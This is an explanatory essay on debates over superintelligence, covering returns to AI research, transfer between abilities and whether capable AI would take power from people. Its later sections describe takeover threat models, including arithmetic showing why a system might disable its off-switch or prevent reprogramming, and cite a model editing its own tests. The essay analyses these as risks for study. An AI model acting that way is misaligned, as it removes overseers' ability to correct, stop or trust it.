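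That makes their argument a prediction about performance, and later evidence counts against it. GPT-4.5 has since passed for a person in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Five minutes of chat isn't dialogue "in its full generality", so Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that machines would fail in longer or stranger conversations. But a machine can outperform people without predicting a complex system perfectly, because people can't do that either. The atmosphere is a complex system, for example, and computers forecast the weather far better than any unaided person. At most, their argument gives a reason why both machines and people will remain bad at some tasks.

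The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different limit in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could understand. He compares people to computers, because an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can if it has enough time and memory. He thinks a machine could likewise differ from us only in speed and memory, and that we could add to our own. On his view, no idea is beyond us in the way that algebra is beyond a dog.

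If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence can't exist. But his argument doesn't rule out the other two forms, and time and memory matter a great deal in practice. Reading Alpöge's 17 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half, without pausing to think. The Riemann proof is also a small test of Deutsch's view. He would expect mathematicians to find an explanation in it eventually, perhaps a short one. If they failed after decades of trying with machine help, that would be some evidence against him, though he could always say they needed more time.

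### Do the returns diminish?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that each improvement in AI will keep speeding up the next for long, though he doesn't claim that superhuman AI is impossible. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process moves only as fast as its slowest part, and that physical resources eventually run short. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

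Improvement speeds up only if AI systems' research speed grows faster than the amount of research each further improvement requires. Suppose that each time AI systems become twice as good, they do research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes a year and a half and the tenth takes 38 years, so improvement slows down. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so this pattern would break down at some point, but possibly at a very high level of ability.

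Bloom's figure can therefore support either side. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so an 18-fold rise means that each doubling needed only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. Returns diminished, but only mildly, and a research force that doubled each time would easily exceed that requirement. Thorstad can answer that doubling chip density doesn't double research output. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

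But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. So if a program gains 400 rating points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Neither scale measures how much a better program would contribute to designing the next one.

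Thorstad's case for slow progress is stronger where research needs experiments. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips, electricity and time. A thousand brilliant agents sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. This could slow an intelligence explosion considerably, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

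Measuring the race directly would require holding computing power and staff constant and seeing whether each doubling took more or less time than the last. The companies are increasing both so quickly that their published trends can't show this.

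## Do gains in one ability carry over to others?

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if other abilities rise along with skill at AI research. Otherwise the explosion would produce a system that is excellent at designing AI but can't do much else. Wang makes a similar assumption when he reasons that a model able to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis can also automate AI research. Both arguments rely on transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another.

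### Hives, dams and rockets

Yudkowsky has long held that intelligence is powerful because it is broad. In a 2008 essay he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who watches them can work out how to build both. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, describes intelligence as predicting and steering the world, neither of which is tied to any one subject.

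In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought the AI probably wouldn't need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the moon without many generations of natural selection against bad rocket engineers.

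His explanation is that problems share structure, so a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, just as the same laws of arithmetic apply whether people are pooling apples or dividing them. For example, someone fixing a program and someone proving a theorem both do better if they try a simple case first and check each step before building on it. A system that learned these habits from fixing programs could use them to prove theorems.

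Soares doesn't expect a system's goals to carry over in the same way. Natural selection favored people who had descendants, but people invented condoms once they could reason about this. He thinks that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment means pursuing what the makers intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of his argument, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further, and traces the disagreement partly to how much supervision each side assumes. Soares's warning depends on abilities carrying over widely.

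Soares's main evidence for this is human evolution, which he calls the one real example we have of intelligence developing. A single example is weak evidence, especially since engineers don't train machines the way natural selection shaped brains. Soares also admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. But researchers now have test scores from hundreds of AI models, and they can train a model on one subject and test how its performance on others changes.

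### One number for many tests

Scott Alexander thinks that machines that do well at one thing also do well at others. The scores support him. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which looks for a few numbers that can stand in for many. They rescale the scores on each benchmark, or standard test, so that the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of spread, is 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum

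w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

that varies most from model to model. Here z₁ to zₙ are one model's scores on n benchmarks and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

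(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the 12 benchmarks are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the first component's share of the variance is one twelfth. If the models' scores on all 12 rise and fall in exact proportion, r is 1 and a single number per model captures all the differences in their scores. Researchers call the first component a general factor when it is large and all its weights are positive. Charles Spearman described a general factor in people's test scores in 1904.

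Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed 77 models that had completed only the first stage of training. The first principal component of their test scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers could also use the components to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, based on the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

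Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same in newer models, using 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Four of his 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. For that average, the formula gives a share of 81 percent, and the actual share was 79.4 percent. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

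Epoch AI turned this pattern into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the model scores 50 percent. With an α of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below scores 12 percent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that took different tests can be compared as long as other models took both.

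Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score would not change any prediction, so GPT-5's score of 2.65 and GPT-4's score of 1.60 don't mean that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that even the distances between scores depend on the modeler's assumptions, as they do with IQ.

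### A general factor with no transfer

Suppose a model's score in each subject depends only on how much its laboratory spends on training in that subject, and rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase. One laboratory spends $1 million each on mathematics, law and biology, and its model scores 30 in all three. Another spends $10 million on each and scores 50, and a third spends $100 million on each and scores 70. The scores are perfectly correlated, so the first principal component accounts for all of the variance, even though training in one subject has no effect on scores in the others. If the third laboratory had spent only $1 million on law, its model would have scored 30 in law and still scored 70 in mathematics and biology.

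A general factor in benchmark scores can come from budgets alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately and customers want them all. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

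In humans, too, those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but practice often helps only with the thing practiced. In an experiment that Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published in 1980, practice raised the number of digits a student could repeat from seven to 79, but his limit for letters was still about six.

A general factor can also appear because abilities improve together over time. Among schoolchildren of all ages, reading skill correlates with shoe size, because both increase as children grow. Newer AI models do better on nearly every test, so mixing old and new models makes scores on different tests correlate too. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, where the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. One of its benchmarks includes models released from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

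Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score what the model's release date would predict. He found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the subtraction, the factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 percentage points. The remaining share isn't evidence of transfer, because companies that release models in the same month can have very different budgets. The subtraction may also have removed some real transfer, since transfer may be one reason newer models are better.

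The small departures from a single factor give a little more evidence about which world we are in. In Epoch's analysis, the first component accounted for about half of the variance. The second, barely distinguishable from noise, was associated with doing well on agentic tasks and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on agents that write code, and the lowest were all from OpenAI. If skill at programming carried over fully, Anthropic's models should have been just as strong in mathematics. Epoch treats this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems right because it comes from a few models from 2024 and 2025.

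### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether training on one subject improves another, researchers have to change the training and hold everything else fixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They started from the version that had only learned to predict text and gave it further training on mathematics problems alone. One copy tried the problems itself and got a reward for each correct final answer. Another copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The scores are percentages:

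| Test | Before | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

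After reward training, the model did better on every test in the table, although it had practiced only mathematics. This contradicts a strict version of the contingent view, in which each ability needs its own training. Imitation made the model nearly as good at mathematics but worse at programming, medicine, common sense and following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw the same difference when they tested more than 20 existing models. Most of the models that were good at mathematics hadn't improved much at other tasks, but gains carried over more in models trained by reward than in those trained by imitation.

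The biggest gain in the table, on the planning test ACPBench, probably isn't evidence that skill in mathematics carried over. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reward-trained model, this comes to about 80 percent on the other reasoning tests. But nearly nine tenths of the relative gain on those tests comes from ACPBench, because the model's starting score there was so low. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, reached 69.3 on ACPBench even though its AIME score rose only from 13 to 16, so the planning gain can't have depended on getting much better at contest mathematics. The original model may have scored low only because it didn't give its answers in the form the test required, a problem almost any further training would have fixed.

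The other gains shrink as the subject gets further from mathematics. The reward-trained model gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but fewer than 3 in medicine and less than 1 in following instructions. This is roughly what we would expect if methods transfer and facts don't. Working through equations can teach a model to check its steps, but not what dose of a drug to give. Ruis and colleagues found a similar split when they traced answers to training documents.

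Imitation did so much damage because it changed the model's behavior far more than reward training did. Huan and colleagues found this even on questions that had nothing to do with mathematics. When they compared word choices before and after training, the reward-trained model had mostly shifted connecting words such as "but" and "so", while the imitating model had shifted many words that were irrelevant to the task. A model that learns from its own attempts can keep most of its habits and change only those that affect the score, but a model that copies someone else's text has to adopt that writer's habits too.

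This supports a modest form of Soares's mechanism. Practice in one subject taught the model something it could use in others, and the change in connecting words suggests that part of what it learned was a way of reasoning. But its earlier training had already included a great deal of science and code. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, reward training may mostly have made the model more reliable at using what it had already learned. Soares's argument requires a system that goes well beyond its training, and a rise from 43 to 58 percent on a science exam falls far short of mastering physics. The network trained on planetary orbits shows how little can carry over.

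### How Claude learned to break into software

Anthropic reported a more striking case in April 2026. Its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at finding security holes in software and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on weaknesses in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

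Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* likewise attributes the model's strength in security directly to its broader ability with code and agentic tasks.

The improvement seems real. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found it better than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model a major advance in writing exploits. Neither finding shows what caused the advance. The model also improved in many other areas. According to R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026), it beat the best listed competitor on all but one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's report, though the figures are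 Anthropic's own. Such broad gains fit the deep world, but spending more on every area would also produce them.

If Anthropic's account is right, this is transfer between closely related skills. An engineer who understands a program well enough to repair it already knows most of what is needed to break it, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both. The model's training text presumably also included a lot about security, which would count as preparation even if nobody set out to train it for attacks.

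Outsiders can't check how Anthropic trained the model. The clearest test would be to train two copies that differ only in whether they practice ordinary programming, then compare how well they write exploits, but this would be extremely expensive at this scale. Still, a company's denial that it aimed at a dangerous skill is some evidence here, because the company is describing a result it didn't fully plan. A model can gain a skill as a by-product of training for a related one, so what developers trained for is an unreliable guide to what the model can do.

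### Five small kiwis

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that today's systems generalize badly. She describes their abilities as uneven, with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. Her clearest example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 190, but subtracting the small ones gives 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on these altered problems.

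A model that had learned the general method would ignore the size of the kiwis. But textbook word problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model can do well in training by using every number it sees. Mitchell gives a similar example from medicine, in which a network trained on pictures of skin lesions learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer because doctors had more often included one when photographing malignant lesions. General methods help in training, as Soares says, but so do shortcuts like these, and training doesn't favor the general method until the model meets a problem on which the shortcut fails.

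People take shortcuts too. In a French experiment from around 1980, most of the young pupils asked for a ship captain's age calculated it from the number of sheep and goats on board. Nobody concludes from this that children can't generalize, but older children stop making the mistake without practicing thousands of captain problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the difference between people and models is fundamental. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

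High scores can hide this weakness. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included the earlier problems or close copies of them. If many benchmarks have leaked into training data, the general factor may partly reflect how much of the test material each model was trained on.

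She also writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. This is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because those come from comparing different models, while her point is about different skills within one model. Suppose an old model scores 60 percent on algebra and 20 percent on reading clocks, and a new model scores 80 and 40 percent. Both scores rise from one model to the next, which gives a general factor, but each model's ability is still uneven, with a score 40 points lower on clocks than on algebra. A general factor is evidence that the next model will probably improve at most things, but we can't use it to infer how good a particular model is at a task nobody has tested.

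### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that someone can mark. The tests in the mathematics experiment all have correct answers, as do most of the benchmarks behind the general factor. Advice on a divorce or on what to research next has no answer key, so benchmarks mostly leave such work out. A model could lead on all 38 of Ho and colleagues' benchmarks and still have mediocre judgment about which projects deserve ten years of effort.

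Reward training adds to the problem because it needs a quick and reliable score. This would matter little if transfer were strong, because training on proofs would also improve judgment. But if transfer weakens as tasks become less similar, as it did in the mathematics experiment, abilities that nobody can score quickly and reliably will lag behind. That weakens Wang's argument, although AI research is partly checkable. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the prediction penalty more easily than they can judge whether a research question was worth asking.

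### Do the gaps refute generalization?

Uneven performance shows that transfer is incomplete. It would refute generalization only if generalizing required a system good at one thing to be good at everything, a standard people also fail. A model whose programming score rises from 30 to 41 percent after practicing only mathematics has generalized, even if it still miscounts kiwis. The evidence rules out both zero transfer and complete transfer, but leaves a large range between them.

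Soares can reply that his claim is about systems that don't exist yet. He wrote that abilities would generalize well once they started to generalize in the right way, so failures in today's models don't count against him. This reply is consistent, but it makes his claim hard to test. He did name some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and seeing systems reach certain levels of ability without the sudden change he expects. He didn't say which levels, only that he hoped to recognize them.

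Some gaps have closed. GPT-6 Astra learned most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical player, which is hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have practiced. But when a well-known failure disappears, outsiders usually can't tell why. The next model may be generally better at ignoring irrelevant details, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of problems like the one about Oliver's kiwis. Outsiders can distinguish these explanations only by testing for failures that nobody has published, and a test stops being useful for this once developers know about it.

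Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into any training data and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract attention, so a survey of well-known tests may make the gaps look larger than they are.

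Machines could become superhuman at a long list of tasks even with little transfer. In the contingent world, a company with enough money can buy training data and practice tasks for one subject after another. Epoch sees no obvious limit in principle to this, but every benchmark gain would have to be paid for, and progress would slow if investment slowed. Progress would also be weakest on tasks that nobody had thought to include, and those might be the tasks where a machine running a company or a laboratory most needed help.

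The amount of training a model needs to learn a new skill may therefore be better evidence than its scores. If models rely mostly on general methods, one that already knows a hundred trades should need much less practice to learn another than one that knows ten. If each skill has to be learned separately, both should need about the same amount. Developers could measure this directly by giving models of different breadth the same small amount of training in a trade that is new to all of them.

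## Does a machine need understanding to take power from people?

A machine could learn every trade and still do only what its owners want. Ability alone would not amount to a takeover, which requires AI systems to gain decisive control over people against their will. Lanier thinks people who fear this are worrying about the wrong part of the machine.

### Drones and their senders

In a 2014 thought experiment, Lanier imagined that someone works out how to 3-D print small, cheap drones that kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists make so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, a self-directed AI program takes over the printers and does the same thing. He saw no real difference between the two, and added that with enough drones even a random process would be enough to cause the harm. He argued that the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical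 world, and that the AI would be "of little importance". In his view, talk of runaway algorithms lets technologists avoid the harder political problem of keeping people from doing harm with such devices.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now leads, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* that Lanier's claim was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Chimpanzees have hands and stronger arms than ours, but they don't rule the planet. Intelligence wasn't enough by itself, though. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years as a fairly scarce animal, and they needed hands, language and a long accumulation of tools to become anything more.

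Lanier's view fits a land mine, which is equally deadly no matter who buried it. It fits less well when the harm depends on someone deciding what to do next. If a government confiscated every printer that could make the drones, the teenagers would probably be stuck, but a capable planner would look for another weapon. His view fits worst in a computer break-in, where the actuator is an internet connection. Billions of people have one, but none of them will get into a bank's records by typing at random.

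Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about both the devices and the planner. He campaigns against autonomous weapons, and he also thinks that a very capable machine with an internet connection could do irreversible damage. His reply to Lanier and others on Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine", takes its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told the story to warn against confident claims of impossibility, though experts have sometimes been right to make them, as with perpetual-motion machines. He granted that the story doesn't prove AI dangerous. His own worry was about machines that make excellent decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, which doesn't require them to become conscious or evil.

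### Four steps to a takeover

The argument that such a machine would take over has four steps:

1. Some AI system becomes better than people at the tasks that decide who gets their way, such as planning, research, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. Ability doesn't determine goals, so a very capable system can have a goal that leaves out much of what people care about.
3. Whatever its goal is, the system will usually do better at it if it stays switched on, gets more resources and keeps anyone from changing the goal.
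4. People want those resources too and would try to stop the system, so it has a reason to take control away from them, and its abilities let it succeed.

Understanding matters most for the abilities in step 1, which also depend on how far skills carry over from one task to another. To persuade a minister or outwit a general, a system has to use words correctly in new situations and work out what people will do. That takes practical understanding, but not understanding in Searle's sense or conscious experience. The man in the Chinese Room could produce convincing blackmail letters by following rules, and the victims would pay even though he didn't understand the letters.

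The claim about goals doesn't involve understanding. Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. But the thesis implies only that bad goals are possible. To show that they are likely, one has to show that people will fail to give machines the goals they intend, even when they try.

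Russell's reason for expecting failure is mathematical. When a goal depends on only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program runs a factory and decides how many tons of waste, w, go into the river, from 0 to 100. The factory's output is

output = 500 + 0.01w

If the program's goal mentions only output, the best choice is to dump all 100 tons, even though this adds just one unit to the 500. The goal doesn't count harm to the river. If the owners subtract 0.05 for each ton dumped, the best choice is to dump nothing. But they have to think of the river in advance, along with everything else the program could damage for a tiny gain. The program wouldn't always go to the extreme, since it would stop at 30 tons if the benefit of dumping peaked there. It also has no reason to touch something that doesn't affect its goal.

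Step 3 requires some knowledge of the world, but no fear of death. Russell states in his lecture slides that staying in existence and acquiring resources improve the odds of success for any primary goal. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If it can disable the switch with a little effort that lowers the 90 percent to 88, its overall chance rises to 88 percent, so it should disable the switch to improve its odds of finishing. To work this out, it needs only a world model that includes the switch and the effect of using it. A chess engine's model contains only the board, so it never resists its owner.

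Kevin Kelly doubted that a machine would gain anything by locking people out. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, his reply to Lanier, he wrote that people would reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI answered that a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it a reason to prevent the reprogramming. As an example of a decision that creators regretted, MIRI cited Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading nearly bankrupted it before anyone could react. The trading program did this damage without understanding anything, but it didn't gain power over anyone.

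A system with a useful subgoal won't necessarily enter open conflict to pursue it, because the subgoal may not be worth the risk. Suppose the system in the example would succeed in disabling the switch only half the time, and that its operators would shut it down for good if they caught it. Its chance of finishing the task would then be 0.5 × 0.88, or 44 percent, well below the 72 percent it gets by leaving the switch alone. It should try only if it expects to succeed more than about 82 percent of the time. This is reassuring about weak systems, but a weak system's good behavior is poor evidence about a stronger one with the same goal, for which disabling the switch could be worth the risk.

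Whether a machine would take power from people also depends heavily on how ambitious its goal is. MIRI gives the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, so another computer would always help. A machine whose goal is to calculate the first thousand digits could finish on a laptop before anyone tried to interrupt it.

### Grasping a wish and adopting it

Melanie Mitchell thinks the argument wrongly combines enormous ability with a goal no sensible person would have. In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate controller is told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) objected that this machine is supposed to exceed us even in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks common sense. She believes that emotions,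 desires, a sense of self and even our biases are inseparable parts of general intelligence. If so, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with the rest of its intelligence by living in human society, and its values and social judgment would restrain it. She admitted she couldn't prove this, and thought such a machine was many decades away, if not centuries.

She drew support from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't use their own neurons as a calculator, and he saw no reason why an intelligent program should have better access to its hardware. This has held up well for language models. Claude runs on chips that do billions of sums a second, but it adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.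 However, a model with the right software can also write a line of code and have a computer do the sum, so the system as a whole can add very fast, though Hofstadter may be right about the part that thinks.

In February 2021 Mitchell and Russell debated on a podcast whether the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our ...", the motion given in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*. Russell argued for the motion and compared machines with fixed objectives to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a group of computing researchers to which Mitchell belonged, she answered that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term danger, and that people should worry about surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems.

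*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a disagreement over the word "intelligent". Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good". According to the account, Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly and helpful.

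The dispute is only partly about the word "intelligence". Russell's usage is close to the performance definition. Someone who prefers Mitchell's definition can say that the machine in Russell's examples isn't intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. Mitchell also predicted that no machine will have great ability without good sense about what people want. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar claim, that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people.

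Russell answered Brooks that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but they wouldn't count as problems for it because they aren't part of its goal. Even people, who all grow up in human society, can understand what others want without caring about it or adopting it as their own goal. A con artist has to understand what a lonely widow hopes for to get her savings. A reader who commented on the debate gave a gentler example, of a person who finds out what their parents wanted them to want and sticks with their own desires.

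Language models have changed this debate since 2021. The scenario in which a machine causes disaster by taking a request literally now looks dated, because chatbots usually work out what people mean from vague requests. They learned this from human writing, much as Mitchell would have expected. But Soares's example of Claude Code editing its own tests is the kind of failure Russell had in mind. If asked, the model would presumably explain that the tests are there to find faults. Its understanding may still be flawed, because models can explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. But if training rewarded the model for passing tests, better understanding alone wouldn't stop it from editing them.

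Mitchell accepts part of this. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, she acknowledges a serious risk from systems that reach their goals in creative ways their programmers neither expect nor want. But she rejects the idea that anyone could develop intelligence without socialization. Russell could agree with her about socialization and still ask how people would check that it had worked.

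### Would anyone build such a machine?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay, Steven Pinker argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a superhuman robot would have no reason to want to enslave anyone. He says humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because natural selection is a competition, and engineers needn't build that drive into a machine.

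Russell and MIRI worry that control over resources would be useful to a machine, not that the machine would lust for power. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker replied that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. The iPhone doesn't plan anything, so the bee is the better example, and it refutes the idea that every complex system tries to preserve itself. But the bee sacrifices itself because this helps the colony, which fits Russell's view that survival matters only as a means. A machine would presumably let itself be destroyed if that served its goal, but few of the goals people give machines would be served that way.

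Pinker also calls the takeover stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge of the planet without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He holds that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence. He told Russell that designers don't build a car only to go fast, since they also give it brakes and a muffler.

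This is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine can pursue a terrible goal without being stupid. Pinker can reply that he means a machine that misunderstands its instructions, which would be a kind of stupidity. That reply works against the stories about literal-minded genies, but not against Russell's reply to Brooks, in which the machine does understand.

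Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals a system has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. No list of human values includes the color of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He didn't trust testing to catch such gaps, because billions of test calculations had failed to reveal an arithmetic bug in Intel's Pentium chip, which is much simpler than the world. Pinker thought it absurd that anyone would give a powerful system a crude goal, and he saw no need to warn engineers against it.

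Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a machine has a plan and estimates a 60 percent chance that people would value it at 10 and a 40 percent chance that they would value it at −20. If it just goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it lets a person who knows the true value switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so it has a reason not to disable the switch. This works only if the machine is uncertain and rates the person's judgment above its own. It also relies heavily on understanding, because the machine has to learn what people want from what they say and do. Russell also admits that people's wishes can change, and that it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them.

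Pinker and Russell disagreed less about the future than one might expect. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because we would probably get early warnings and respond to them. But he thought people could respond only if somebody was allowed to describe what might go wrong. Pinker worried that such descriptions would scare people away from a useful technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. Russell thought the nuclear industry shrank because it hadn't paid enough attention to its risks.

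Pinker's most practical objection is that an AI without human help would be an "impotent brain in a vat". This was a reasonable description in 2019, and it still fits a model that can only answer questions. But such a model isn't worth much to customers, and people readily help an AI when it makes them money, so companies now connect their models to the internet and let them run programs.

### Intelligence and power

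In the same conversation, Russell passed on an idea from the computer designer Danny Hillis, that the fossil fuel industry already acts like a badly designed AI. It pursues profit, ignores most other human concerns, and has outwitted people who have been warning about the climate for a century. No single mind directs the industry, and the preferences of the people in it matter little. So an organization can gain a great deal of power even if the organization as a whole understands nothing. But the industry employs many lawyers and engineers who understand their work, so it isn't an example of power without any understanding. It also needed pipelines, money and friendly politicians, which cleverness doesn't automatically provide.

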